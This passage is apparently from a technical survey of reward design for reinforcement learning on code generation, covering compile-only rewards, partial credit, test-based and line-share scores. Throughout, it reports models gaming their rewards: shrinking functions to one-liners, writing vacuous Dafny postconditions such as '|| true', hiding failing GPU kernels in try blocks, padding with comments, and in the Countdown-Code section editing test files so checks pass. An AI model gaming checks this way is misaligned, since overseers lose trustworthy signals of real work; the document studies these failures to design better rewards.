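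With no KL penalty, no single policy is best. Every policy whose programs always compile scores 1, whether it writes a thousand different programs or the same one every time, so the result depends on how training proceeds. If each round reweights the two lengths only by how often they compile, an even split becomes 71:29, then 86:14, then 94:6, and reaches 99:1 after five rounds. Korbak and colleagues trained a model on the pass/fail reward alone, with no penalty, and it came to write mostly one-line functions.

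### When the incentive is harmless

One objection is that the prompt can determine how much the model writes. If the base model responds to a request for a complete exam-marks program with fifty lines 99% of the time and a five-line stub 1% of the time, conditioning on success raises the share of stubs only to 2.4%. Stubs therefore stay rare if training gets near that ideal. But for a model that can learn only length, the same penalty of 0.04 would still raise their share above 99.9%. The prompt influences what the model tries, but the compiler doesn't check whether the program does what the prompt asked.

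A firmer method is to enforce a minimum length, as Wang and colleagues did for CompCoder. Their compile reward produced a gain of nearly 30 points, while similarity to the original code barely changed, at 64.71 against 64.47. A compile reward can therefore produce large gains without obviously thinning the code, at least when the model is filling in the last 25 tokens of a function someone else wrote. However, similarity is a crude measure, and a fixed length doesn't guarantee content. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a reward based on a compiler and a style checker produced web apps that compiled about 74% of the time and displayed a blank page.

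Avoiding errors is also part of programming well. An experienced programmer uses the standard sorting function instead of writing a new one, partly because there is less to get wrong. If a model learns to do the exam-marks task in 20 lines instead of 50, it has avoided errors and improved the program, as long as the shorter program still does the task. Tests can check this, but the compiler's verdict can't. When Jain and colleagues trained CodeGen on a compile-only reward, its compile rate rose but its test pass rate fell, so it had not become better at programming.

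Finally, some users accept a suggestion in a code editor and never send broken code back to the model, so its ability to repair code doesn't help them. A reward for good first attempts suits these users, provided that something else ensures the suggestions are useful. The case for this reward is weaker when the model can run a compiler while it works. Chen and colleagues built a system that writes five candidate programs, gives the model one chance to fix each failure using the compiler's diagnostics, and chooses one program using tests the model wrote. Without extra training, the compile rate across the eight models rose from 84.93% to 94.89%, and the share of programs that behaved correctly rose from 74.63% to 83.31%.

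## Experiments with compile-only rewards

A compile-only reward can lead a model to write simpler programs, or it can raise the compile rate without making the programs more correct. Evidence of one problem isn't evidence of the other, because a model can stop making syntax errors and still misunderstand every task. Korbak and colleagues measured program size. Later studies mostly measured whether the programs worked, or described what the model wrote instead of a real answer.

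### Functions that shrank to one line

Korbak and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 713,000 short Python functions they collected from GitHub. The model generated functions without a prompt, so it had no specified task to complete. Every function in the training data compiled, but only 56% of the generated functions did, even though the compile check, `codeop`, tests only syntax.

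They then trained the model with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, for 250 updates of 2,048 functions each. A function earned 1 if it compiled and 0 if it didn't, and there was no KL penalty. The compile rate rose quickly and by a large margin. Meanwhile, the functions became much shorter, counted in characters. Their syntax trees, which have a node for each grammatical part such as an assignment or a call, also had far fewer nodes. Most functions ended up as one-liners like this:

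```python
def summary(self):
    return self._series
```

Korbak and colleagues print 14 random samples, 11 of which have a single-statement body, compared with 3 of 13 from the base model.

Programmers write many methods like these, which only return a stored value. The base model had learned to write them too, and the reward made it do so far more often.

Training reduced almost every category of syntax error, including the most common one, which had affected 30% of the base model's functions. The model may have learned more Python or only written less of it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

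Two standard diversity scores improved after this training, which could have hidden the problem. One penalizes repeated tokens within a function, and the other penalizes phrases shared between functions. Short functions have little room for either. But when Korbak and colleagues counted tokens across 1,000 samples, they found that the model was using a narrower range.

### A failed remedy and KL-DPG

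Korbak and colleagues also tried a reward meant to keep the policy near the base model. The reward was a function's probability under the base model if it compiled, and 0 if it didn't. The compile rate stayed flat for a while, then jumped to 100%. By then the model was writing the same function every time, a two-line method named `set_OwnerId`.

Simple arithmetic explains the collapse. Suppose two functions compile, and the base model writes one with probability 0.003 and the other with probability 0.001. If the policy writes only these two, with a share $s$ for the likelier one, its average reward is

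$$0.003\,s + 0.001\,(1 - s)$$

This is highest when $s = 1$, so the best policy never writes the other function. A KL penalty would discourage that, but this experiment did not use one.

Their own method, KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient (KL-DPG), aims for the base model's distribution conditioned on successful compilation, which a small KL penalty also favours in theory. Since 56% of the base model's functions compile, the target makes each of these 1/0.56, or about 1.8, times as likely and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the base model is $\log(1/0.56)$, or about 0.58, so a perfect compile rate doesn't require the model to change very much.

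Training works as follows:

1. Draw a function $y$ from a proposal model $q$, which starts as a copy of the base model $a$.
2. Ignore the function if it doesn't compile. If it does, give it the weight $a(y)/q(y)$.
3. Adjust the policy to make $y$ more likely, in proportion to that weight.
4. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than $q$ is, replace $q$ with a copy of the policy.

At the start, $q$ is the base model, so every compiling function has a weight of 1 and the average update is the same as with the plain compile reward. Suppose the policy later writes a certain one-liner four times as often as the base model does. REINFORCE then rewards that one-liner four times as often, which makes it even more common. In KL-DPG, once $q$ matches the policy, each copy of the one-liner has a weight of only 1/4, so the extra copies have no extra effect. On average, KL-DPG does the same as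 ordinary training on the base model's compiling functions.

KL-DPG also raised the compile rate, but it kept the base model's diversity and shortened the functions only slightly. The resulting model was a little better than the base model at predicting human-written code. This is good evidence that the compile rate can rise without the model writing programs that do less, and that how training uses the compiler's pass/fail result matters a great deal.

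Korbak and colleagues didn't combine the compile reward with a KL penalty, the standard remedy, so we don't know how much shrinkage the penalty would have prevented. KL-DPG in this form also works only without a prompt, because the base model's compile rate, which sets the scale of the target, differs from one prompt to the next. The experiment included no tasks or tests, so we also don't know whether the longer functions were more useful than the one-liners.

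### Java that compiles and fails its tests

Jain and colleagues trained CodeT5, a code model, using only compiler feedback as the reward. When prompted for a program that adds three integers and prints "bust" if the sum is at least 22 and "win" otherwise, the model produced nonsense that passed every check.

Their remedy, RLCF (reinforcement learning with coordinated feedback), adds a discriminator to the compiler check. The discriminator is a network built on CodeBERT, a model that turns code into numerical representations. It takes the prompt, the code model's answer and a reference solution, and estimates which of the two programs is the reference. The code model's reward ranges from −1 to 1 and rises with the estimated likelihood that its answer is the reference. An answer that doesn't compile gets −1 without going to the discriminator. Each prompt therefore needs a reference solution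 but no tests.

The discriminator isn't enough by itself either. When Jain and colleagues removed the compiler, CodeT5 wrote programs that resembled the reference solutions but contained trivial errors, and compilation errors rose sharply.

They also measured what the compile reward does alone. For this they adapted CodeRL, an existing training method, to use a binary compile reward of +1 or −1. As a control, they gave other copies of the models ordinary next-token training on Java, with no reward. Finally, they fine-tuned every version on short Java problems and tested it on held-out ones. The results, in per cent, were:

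| Model and training | Compile rate, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 10 attempts | Pass rate, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 60.68 | 4.54 | 8.64 | 11.34 |
| more Java, no reward | 66.18 | 5.20 | 8.87 | 11.34 |
| compile-only reward | 72.39 | 3.62 | 6.35 | 9.28 |
| RLCF | 71.82 | 5.08 | 10.15 | 13.40 |
| CodeT5 (770 million parameters) | 56.44 | 4.17 | 7.66 | 9.27 |
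| more Java, no reward | 59.90 | 4.68 | 9.10 | 11.85 |
| compile-only reward | 61.65 | 4.15 | 9.47 | 12.88 |
| RLCF | 62.68 | 6.32 | 12.26 | 16.49 |

Training CodeGen with the compile-only reward produced the highest compile rate in the table but the lowest pass rates of any CodeGen version. The share of its compiling programs that passed the tests fell from about 7.5% before this training to 5.0% afterwards.

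CodeT5's results are less clear. Its pass rate at one attempt hardly changed, but at 100 attempts it rose from 9.27% to 12.88%. These percentages fit a test set of 194 problems, so CodeT5 went from solving 18 problems to solving 25. The version trained on more Java without the reward solved 23. Most of the gain may therefore have come from the extra Java, with the compile reward accounting for the other two problems.

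In the experiment, a compile-only reward raised the compile rate of both models but didn't reliably raise their pass rates. Only one of the two models got clearly worse, so the result doesn't establish that such a reward generally harms correctness. It also doesn't show that the programs became simpler, because Jain and colleagues didn't measure their length. The fine-tuning before the test would have taught the models to write full solutions again, so any shortening could have partly disappeared by then.

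The discriminator may not account for all of RLCF's improvement in pass rates, because RLCF also used a different training algorithm, penalised unused variables and placed the penalty for an error near where it occurred. The discriminator probably did contribute, though. RLCF raised CodeT5's pass rate at one attempt from 10.28% to 12.69% on a set of arithmetic word problems, and better compiling can't explain that gain because almost every program compiled anyway.

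### Larger models and an unfamiliar language

These models were tiny by current standards. In a newer test, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, used GRPO to train four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems. In one set of runs, an answer earned 1 if Python could parse it and 0 if not. They then compared the pass rates, in per cent, with those of the untrained models on three sets of problems:

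| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 → 89.6 | 82.5 → 84.4 | 29.7 → 29.5 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 → 84.1 | 85.2 → 86.0 | 33.4 → 33.2 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 → 66.5 | 76.5 → 79.4 | 17.4 → 16.7 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 → 49.4 | 70.1 → 65.1 | 13.4 → 10.0 |

The syntax reward hardly affected Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, which write one token after another, as CodeGen does. Qwen's gain on HumanEval was two of 164 problems. Even the direction of these small changes is unreliable. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen with the same reward, it improved on all three benchmarks after training on easy problems but got worse on all three after training on medium ones.

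The likely reason is that these models rarely write Python that doesn't parse, so GRPO has little to learn from. In that case, a syntax reward mostly wastes computing time but does little damage. This is the strongest evidence that rewarding valid syntax doesn't always cause a collapse like the one in Korbak's experiment.

DiffuCoder did get much worse. It and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with a block of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that DiffuCoder may have learned to pass the syntax check without solving the problems. They also suggest that a model with a fixed number of tokens to fill can't respond to a reward by changing the length of its output, so the reward affects its choice of tokens instead. They didn't test either idea or report how long or complex the programs were.

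Of the five rewards that Ouyang and colleagues tested individually, only the syntax reward lowered DiffuCoder's scores on all three benchmarks. Rewarding the share of tests passed lowered its HumanEval score to 59.1% but raised its MBPP score to 72.0%. Using a score from Pylint, a program that looks for likely defects in code without running it, as the reward improved all three scores.

At the other extreme, a model may fail so often that it has no successes to learn from. In *AwkAI*, a student project, Mishra (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write commands in Awk, a text-processing language. The initial reward was 1 for a command with the right output and 0.2 for one that ran but gave the wrong output, so even a trivial command would have earned something. But few of the model's commands compiled, and the average reward didn't visibly rise over three passes through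 the data, even after Mishra changed the reward. The result therefore doesn't show whether a compile reward would have made the commands simpler.

### Trivial specifications in Dafny

The clearest recent evidence comes from Dafny, a language in which models fail often but not always. A Dafny programmer can write a specification alongside the code, with preconditions that describe the inputs the code accepts and postconditions that describe what must be true of the result. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification.

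In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for programs that lacked them. The model earned one reward if the program compiled with its new specification and another if the verifier could prove that the program met it. A proof is far stronger evidence than a successful compilation, but the model also chose what to prove, and some claims are very easy to prove.

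One program in their examples searches a grid for a princess, marked `p`, and returns her position. The reference specification requires that the grid contain a princess and promises that the returned cell holds her. After training on the verifier's reward, a model wrote this postcondition instead:

```
ensures -1 <= position.0 < n && -1 <= position.1 < n
```

The claim is only that each coordinate lies between −1 and the edge of the grid. It is true and the verifier accepts it, but a function that always returned the top left corner would also satisfy it.

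Other specifications were emptier. One listed more than a dozen postconditions unrelated to the program, such as `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`. In another, the claims ended with `|| true` ("or true"), so they could never be false.

Yan and colleagues measured the damage by checking whether each specification was at least as strong as a reference written by Claude, another language model. To count, it had to accept every input that the reference accepted and promise at least as much about the result. The verifier can check both conditions automatically. They then made this comparison part of the reward, as a remedy. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of specifications that the verifier accepted, and the second is the percentage at least as strong as the reference:

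| Model size | Fine-tuning only | Verifier's reward | With the comparison added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the verifier's reward raised acceptance by 37 points but the share of strong specifications by only 4. Adding the comparison lowered acceptance by about 10 points and raised the share of strong specifications by 14. The smallest model had the highest acceptance rate, 92.8%, but this is hard to attribute to skill because only 20.7% of its specifications were as strong as the reference.

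Yan and colleagues write that the share of strong specifications kept falling during training on the verifier's reward, but in their table the share ends higher than it started. Both could be true if it rose early and then declined. It is safer to conclude that this reward improved quality very little, and that longer training might have made it worse. These runs also had no KL penalty, so we can't tell from them how well one would have worked.

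The result fits the argument that a pass/fail reward favours whatever the model can't get wrong, but not the narrower prediction that programs will get shorter. A postcondition such as `500 <= 5000` adds a line without risking a failure, so the reward gives the model no reason to leave it out. A trainer who monitored only output length could miss this kind of simplification.

### Irrelevant theorems in Lean

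Something similar happens when models translate problems from ordinary English into formal statements in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *FormaRL* (2025) rewards a statement only if Lean accepts its syntax and a language model judges that it matches the original problem. Without the matching condition, the model quickly learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Without the syntax condition, it copied the English text into its answer, which matched the problem well but wasn't Lean.

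This is similar to what happened with RLCF, where each judge prevented the failure that the other allowed. It also resembles the collapse onto `set_OwnerId`, although in Lean the model had a different prompt each time and ignored it. A prompt doesn't prevent collapse if the reward doesn't depend on the prompt.

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the theorems in this kind of work use the keyword `sorry` in place of a proof. Compilation therefore confirms only that the statement is well formed, not that it is true or that it is the statement someone asked for. The paper still recommends adding the compiler's pass/fail result to a reward for matching the original meaning, which is sensible, since *FormaRL* needed both.

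### Kernels that avoid the hard part

Experiments with GPU kernels provide many examples of models avoiding difficult code, but the rewards also depend on the kernels' results, so these experiments are related evidence rather than tests of a compile-only reward.

One task in *AutoTriton* (2025) combined a convolution, a fairly complicated calculation, with a ReLU, which just replaces negative numbers with zero. The model often wrote a kernel for the ReLU and left the convolution to PyTorch, a standard library that already has a working version. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) calls this lazy optimisation, because the code is correct but avoids most of the work. In its example, a model wrote a kernel for one summation and left everything else to the library.

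Some models avoided the required work entirely. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that copy their input unchanged, kernels whose output the program ignores, and kernels that the program never calls. GPT-5 is much stronger than CodeGen or GPT-2, so greater capability alone doesn't stop a model from avoiding the work when the reward allows it.

Baronio and colleagues found that their model hid errors from the checker by putting a faulty kernel inside a `try` block, which catches errors, and having the program fall back on PyTorch if the kernel failed. The program then gave the right answer even though the kernel didn't work. The researchers responded by giving a reward of 0 to any kernel that contained `try` or `except`, or that called the relevant parts of PyTorch. Rules like these only stop tricks that someone has already noticed.

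## Rewards for running and passing tests

If a problem comes with tests, the trainer can run each program on them and base the reward on the results. The `absVal` that returns −5 for 5 then fails, even though it compiles. The simplest such reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, so an empty program gets 0. But this is stricter than a compile reward, so there are more groups in which every sample fails. Many designs therefore give partial credit to failing programs, and some of these designs bring back part of the incentive to write simple programs.

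### CodeRL's four outcomes

Le, Wang and colleagues, in *CodeRL* (2022), scored each program by how far it got:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| does not compile | −1 |
| compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| passes all tests | +1 |

A program that does nothing useful now gets −0.3 at best, where a compile-only reward would give it +1. The average reward is

$$-1 + 0.4\,P(\text{compiles}) + 0.3\,P(\text{runs}) + 1.3\,P(\text{passes})$$

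so the compile reward is still there, with a little under a third of the weight of passing.

For the exam-marks prompt, a five-line program that prints "Average: 0" gets −0.3. A fifty-line program that is correct except for a missing semicolon gets −1, the same as random characters, because all compile failures still get the same reward. Telling them apart requires more detail from the compiler, such as the share of lines without errors.

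The model gains by writing the longer program only if that program works often enough. Suppose again that each line is 98% reliable, and that programs which compile never crash. The five-line program averages a reward of −0.37. If a share $q$ of the fifty-line programs that compile also pass the tests, the fifty-line programs average $-0.75 + 0.47q$, which is higher only if $q$ is above about 80%. If each line is 99.9% reliable, a $q$ of 2.5% is enough. As with a compile-only reward, the incentive to write simple programs is strongest for the models that make the most mistakes.

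The incentive to write short, useless programs is also strongest on the hardest prompts. If seven of eight programs fail to compile and the eighth is the five-line one, GRPO gives the short program an advantage of 2.65, as it would with a compile-only reward. Even when the group contains a correct program, the useless ones can still become more likely. For example, if one program is correct, three are short ones that run and four don't compile, their advantages are 2.29, 0.29 and −0.79 respectively.

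CodeRL predates GRPO and uses a different baseline, the score of the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. If that baseline program doesn't compile, the five-line program scores 0.7 above it. If the baseline program runs but fails a test, training makes the five-line program neither more nor less likely.

Two other parts of CodeRL probably limit any drift towards short programs. Le and colleagues kept training the model on human solutions, with the same weight as the reward. They also trained a critic, a smaller network that predicts which of the four outcomes a program will have, and used its predictions to weight individual tokens.

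The experiments used CodeT5 and APPS, a collection of Python problems from coding websites. The full method solved 2.20% of the 5,000 test problems at the first attempt, compared with 2.00% before reinforcement learning, a gain of ten problems. It solved 1.62% without the critic and 1.36% without the baseline. No experiment replaced the four scores with a plain pass/fail reward, so these results can't show whether partial credit helped.

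### Similarity to a reference solution

Shojaee and colleagues kept the same four scores in their system, PPOCoder, and added two measures of similarity to a reference program:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \frac{\text{matching sub-trees}}{\text{sub-trees in reference}} + \frac{\text{matching data-flow links}}{\text{data-flow links in reference}} - \text{KL penalty}$$

A sub-tree is a piece of the program's syntax tree, such as an `if` statement and its contents. A data-flow link connects a variable to the one its value comes from. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1.

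These terms can give different rewards to programs that fail to compile. If a fifty-line program has one type error but matches 95% of the reference on both measures, it gets −1 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 0.9. The program that prints "Average: 0" might match 5% on each and get −0.2, so the fifty-line program now scores higher, as it should.

This reward can score a correct solution below a faulty one if the correct solution looks different from the reference. Suppose the reference is the correct `absVal`, with its `if` statement. The faulty version with `x > 0` has the same data flow, so if it matches 90% of the syntax sub-trees, it gets −0.3 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.6. Another programmer might write `return Math.max(x, -x);`, which is also correct. If it matches only 20% of the sub-trees and 30% of the data-flow links, it gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. The faulty version can score higher because passing the tests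 instead of failing them raises the reward by 1.3, while similarity can add up to 2.

Le and colleagues had rejected code similarity as a reward because it correlates poorly with correctness. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They recommend execution as the main reward wherever tests exist, but allow similarity only as a supplement that stays consistent with the final test results. One way to ensure this is to grant the extra reward only to programs that pass, as *Posterior-GRPO*, one of the surveyed methods, does with a score for the quality of the model's reasoning. But a similarity score restricted this way could no longer distinguish between failed programs, which was the reason for adding it.

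On APPS, PPOCoder solved 1.74% of problems at the first attempt, against 1.71% for CodeRL. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems that neither model had trained on, PPOCoder solved 68.2% with 80 attempts per problem, against 63.0% for CodeRL. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to PPO and to using a KL penalty instead of further training on human solutions. The similarity terms changed too, so the comparison can't separate the causes. The researchers' experiment on individual reward terms measured compile rates for Java programs translated into Python, without any tests, so it doesn't show the effect of rewarding code that runs or passes tests.

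Shojaee and colleagues also argue that PPOCoder doesn't raise the compile rate by writing simple code. When the model filled in the last 25 tokens of Python functions, the compile rate rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while similarity to the original code went from 68.54 to 69.22. They attribute this to the KL penalty. But the model also earned reward directly for resembling the original, and 25 tokens leave little room to simplify, so the penalty may not be the reason.

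### Smaller rewards for failed programs

*RLPF* uses a similar scale with smaller steps. A response with no usable code gets −0.05, a program that doesn't compile gets 0, one that crashes gets 0.05, and one that gives a wrong answer gets 0.10. The reward for a correct program depends on its speed:

$$R = \max(0.15,\; g + 0.16\,f + 0.10\,e)$$

Each task comes with a slow baseline program and a fast one by an expert. $g$ is the share of the gap between their running times that the new program closes. $f$ is 1 if the new program beats the baseline, $e$ is 1 if it at least matches the expert's program, and each is otherwise 0. The minimum of 0.15 ensures that any correct program outscores any failed one.

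The experiment trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 1,413 tasks in six languages. These are the results on 306 new tasks:

| Reward used in training | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| full *RLPF* reward | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| without the scores for failed programs | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% | 32.0% |
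| without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% |
| pass/fail on tests only | 50.0% | 31.7% |

Removing partial credit lowered correctness by 15 points. Removing either small bonus for speed lowered it almost as much, though neither has any obvious connection to correctness, so the 15-point drop is not strong evidence for partial credit. The plain pass/fail reward, which has no partial credit or bonuses, came within five points of the full reward. The paper says that the comparisons "cannot establish component necessity".

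The pass/fail reward also led to fewer programs that failed to compile or crashed (60, compared with 90 for the full reward and 225 for the base model). For this model, at least, rewarding compilation wasn't necessary to improve it.

The prompts in this experiment contain the slow baseline, so the safest answer is to return it almost unchanged. A pass/fail reward gives no extra credit for making it faster. After training on that reward, 36.6% of the model's correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% after training on the full reward.

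### Partial credit for small models

A larger reward for running makes simple programs more attractive. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, studied a 1.3-billion-parameter model that often wrote Python programs which computed a value but never printed it. About a quarter of the failures in their earlier tests of several models produced no output. They therefore gave 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without a crash and 0.6 for printing anything at all. If a program passes $k$ of $T$ tests, its score is

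$$0.6 + 0.4\,\frac{k}{T}$$

(They combine this with a score for secure code.) A program that prints "Average: 0" gets 0.6 out of 1 without solving anything.

The exam-marks example shows how much the spacing matters. The last column below gives the share of compiling fifty-line programs that must pass the tests for fifty-line programs to earn more on average than five-line ones. It assumes 98% reliability per line, no crashes, and no credit for passing only some of the tests.

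| Reward | Runs, wrong answer | Doesn't compile | Correct | Pass rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail on tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | anything above 0 |
| *RLPF*, for a program that closes the whole speed gap, without bonuses | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| CodeRL | −0.3 | −1 | 1 | 80% |
| *SecureCodeRL* | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | impossible |

With the *SecureCodeRL* scores, the five-line program averages 0.54, while the fifty-line programs average at most 0.36 even if every one that compiles is correct. Early in training, the reward therefore favors trivial programs over longer ones. Training doesn't have to end in trivial programs, though, since the model also becomes more reliable as it learns.

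*Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used a pass/fail reward first and added partial credit afterwards. On 100 test prompts, 63% of the resulting model's programs had valid syntax, and 9% passed at least one test. With partial credit from the start, only 27% had valid syntax, even though the reward directly gave credit for it. Training on pass/fail alone left the model worse than ordinary fine-tuning had.

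These comparisons suggest that partial credit helped only after a first phase of training, but they don't isolate its effect. In the January pilot, the partial-credit phase continued from an already trained model, so the resulting model had more training than the others. If the later experiment worked the same way, longer training could explain some of the gain. There were also only nine successes, and the test measure is lenient because a program that passes one test may still be wrong.

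### Credit for passing some of the tests

Another option is to give no reward for compiling or running, and partial credit only for tests passed. A program with a missing semicolon and one that runs but passes no tests then both get 0. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that easy tests dominate the most obvious score, the share of tests passed. Most tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B before training. For 53% of the problems, it passed more than nine tenths of the tests over 80% of the time.

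Their method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight:

$$r = \sum_j w_j\,p_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{N_j}$$

$p_j$ is 1 if the program passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails. $\rho_j$ is the share of the sampled programs that pass that test, so the top of the fraction gives harder tests more weight. $N_j$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred easy tests share their influence instead of each adding to it. (The formula also has a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

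Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Only VeRPO's weights favour program B, which has made progress on the hard part of the problem.

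If a problem asks for a yes or no, a trivial program that always prints "no" passes every test with that answer, and could earn half the full reward if the reward is simply the share of tests passed. VeRPO reduces this credit if most of the other programs pass those tests too, but not if few of them do.

VeRPO adds a separate reward for passing every test, which shrinks with each extra attempt. In the main experiments, the model could make up to four attempts and saw the test results after each one. These are the shares of problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, that Qwen3-8B solved after different kinds of training:

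| Reward | Solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO with pass/fail | 31.61% |
| share of tests passed, alone | 29.41% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.68% |
| VeRPO with the plain share of tests passed | 35.75% |
| VeRPO with difficulty weights only | 35.11% |
| full VeRPO | 40.44% |

Of the designs in this section, this one isolates the effect of partial credit most clearly. Removing partial credit lowered performance by 5.76 points, while the remaining 3 points of VeRPO's lead over GRPO came from other changes, such as the smaller reward for late success. Adding the unweighted share of tests passed to the version without partial credit gained only about one point, and using that share alone did worse than pass/fail. Most of the benefit of partial credit therefore came from the weights.

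With pass/fail rewards, 60–70% of groups were uniform, compared with under 25% for most of VeRPO's training. Using the plain share alone also made uniform groups much rarer, but it lowered the score, so a more frequent signal isn't necessarily better. VeRPO helped much less when the model had only one attempt per problem. Its average lead over pass/fail across six benchmarks was then 1.26 points, compared with 3.12 with several attempts.

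### Missing tests and gamed tests

All of these rewards need tests, and *SLMFix* (2025) notes that test suites are prone to errors and take a lot of work to build. VeRPO's training problems had an average of 104 tests each, far more than most ordinary code has. Masud and colleagues recommend comparing code completions with a reference instead, since the target may be a fragment that can't run. They add that running a whole project's tests can take so many resources that lighter substitutes become attractive.

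A model can also get partial credit for steps it hasn't done. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a reward that adds 0.1 for each progress message, such as "loaded data", that a program prints as it runs. A separate copy of the model inserts the print statements. If the model in training wrote them itself, it could print every message without loading any data.

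A model can game even a strict requirement to pass every test if it can change the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measured this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. Training rewarded it for passing the test, with a small additional reward for correct formatting, while the researchers separately checked whether the answer solved the original puzzle.

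Two of the eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, eventually cheated on about 60% of puzzles. It usually changed the target to a number it could reach, much as the models in *Re:Form* chose specifications that were easy to prove.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of those answers passed the test by cheating, so filtering hadn't removed them. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, almost always by removing the check from the test file. As cheating increased, the number of real solutions stopped rising in some models and fell in others. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Llama3.1-8B, however, hardly ever cheated even after the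 same fine-tuning.

The puzzle made cheating unusually easy. Keeping the test and the puzzle's numbers in files that the model can't edit would block both tricks. It would not stop a program from storing the expected answers to tests the model has seen, one of the kinds of cheating Khalifa and colleagues looked for in the ordinary programming problems.

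## Scoring a program by its share of error-free lines

Most reward scales barely distinguish between programs that fail to compile. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026), for example, has only two levels for them, −0.8 for most code that doesn't parse and −0.5 for code that parses but doesn't compile. Diagnostics allow a finer scale because they usually include line numbers. If a program has $N$ lines and the compiler attaches at least one diagnostic to $E$ of them, its error-free line share is

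$$\frac{N - E}{N}$$

A trainer can compute the share of error-free lines without tests or a reference solution. Suppose the three answers to the exam-marks prompt, which tie under a binary compile reward, are each 60 lines long. The answer with the missing semicolon scores 59/60, or 0.98, and the one with type errors on 20 lines scores 0.67. If the compiler reports errors on 57 lines of the random characters, that answer scores 0.05.

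The line share also gives GRPO a training signal when nothing compiles. If seven programs in a group have one faulty line each and the eighth has twenty, a binary reward produces no update. With the line share, each of the seven gets an advantage of 0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65.

### Padding

A five-line program with one faulty line scores 0.80. If the model adds fifteen harmless lines, such as print statements, the score rises to 19/20, or 0.95, although the fault is still there. Repairing the faulty line would have raised the score to 1, so padding earns three quarters of what a repair would. In general, $k$ harmless lines raise the score to

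$$1 - \frac{E}{N + k}$$

which keeps growing as long as the program has a fault to dilute.

A binary compile reward favours short programs, but the line share doesn't. If each line is 98% reliable, the average share is 0.98 for both five-line and fifty-line programs. The line share still rewards avoiding errors, though, because a model can raise its score by writing easier lines. If it follows fifty lines that are each 98% reliable with fifty that can't fail, its average rises to 0.99. A program made up entirely of lines that can't fail scores 1, and the one that prints "Average: 0" comes close to that.

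Even a difference of 0.01 can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If padding is the main difference between the programs in a group, it will largely determine which ones become more likely.

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with a different line score. They trained a second model to score each line and added its scores to the reward, so the policy could raise its reward by writing extra lines that scored highly. They then divided each line's score by the number of lines, which turned the total into an average, much like the line share. The policy could still raise the average by writing excessive comments, which are easier to get right than code.

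### What the compiler marks

The line share uses $E$ to measure how much is wrong with a program, but the number of marked lines also depends on how the compiler handles errors. The missing brace in Harvard's example produced five diagnostics. If they fell on five different lines of a 60-line program, the program would score 0.92. A program of the same length with three unrelated mistakes, each on its own line, would score 0.95, although it needs three repairs instead of one.

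Cascading errors occur because a parser has to guess where to resume after an error. A traditional method called panic mode skips ahead to a point where the parser can continue, but if that point is wrong, the parser reports errors in correct code. *Don't Panic! Better, Fewer, Syntax Errors for LR Parsers* (Diekmann and Tratt, 2018) compared panic mode with a method that searches for the repairs that need the fewest edits. On the same programs, panic mode reported 981,628 error locations and the new method reported about 435,823, so changing only the parser eliminated more than half of them.

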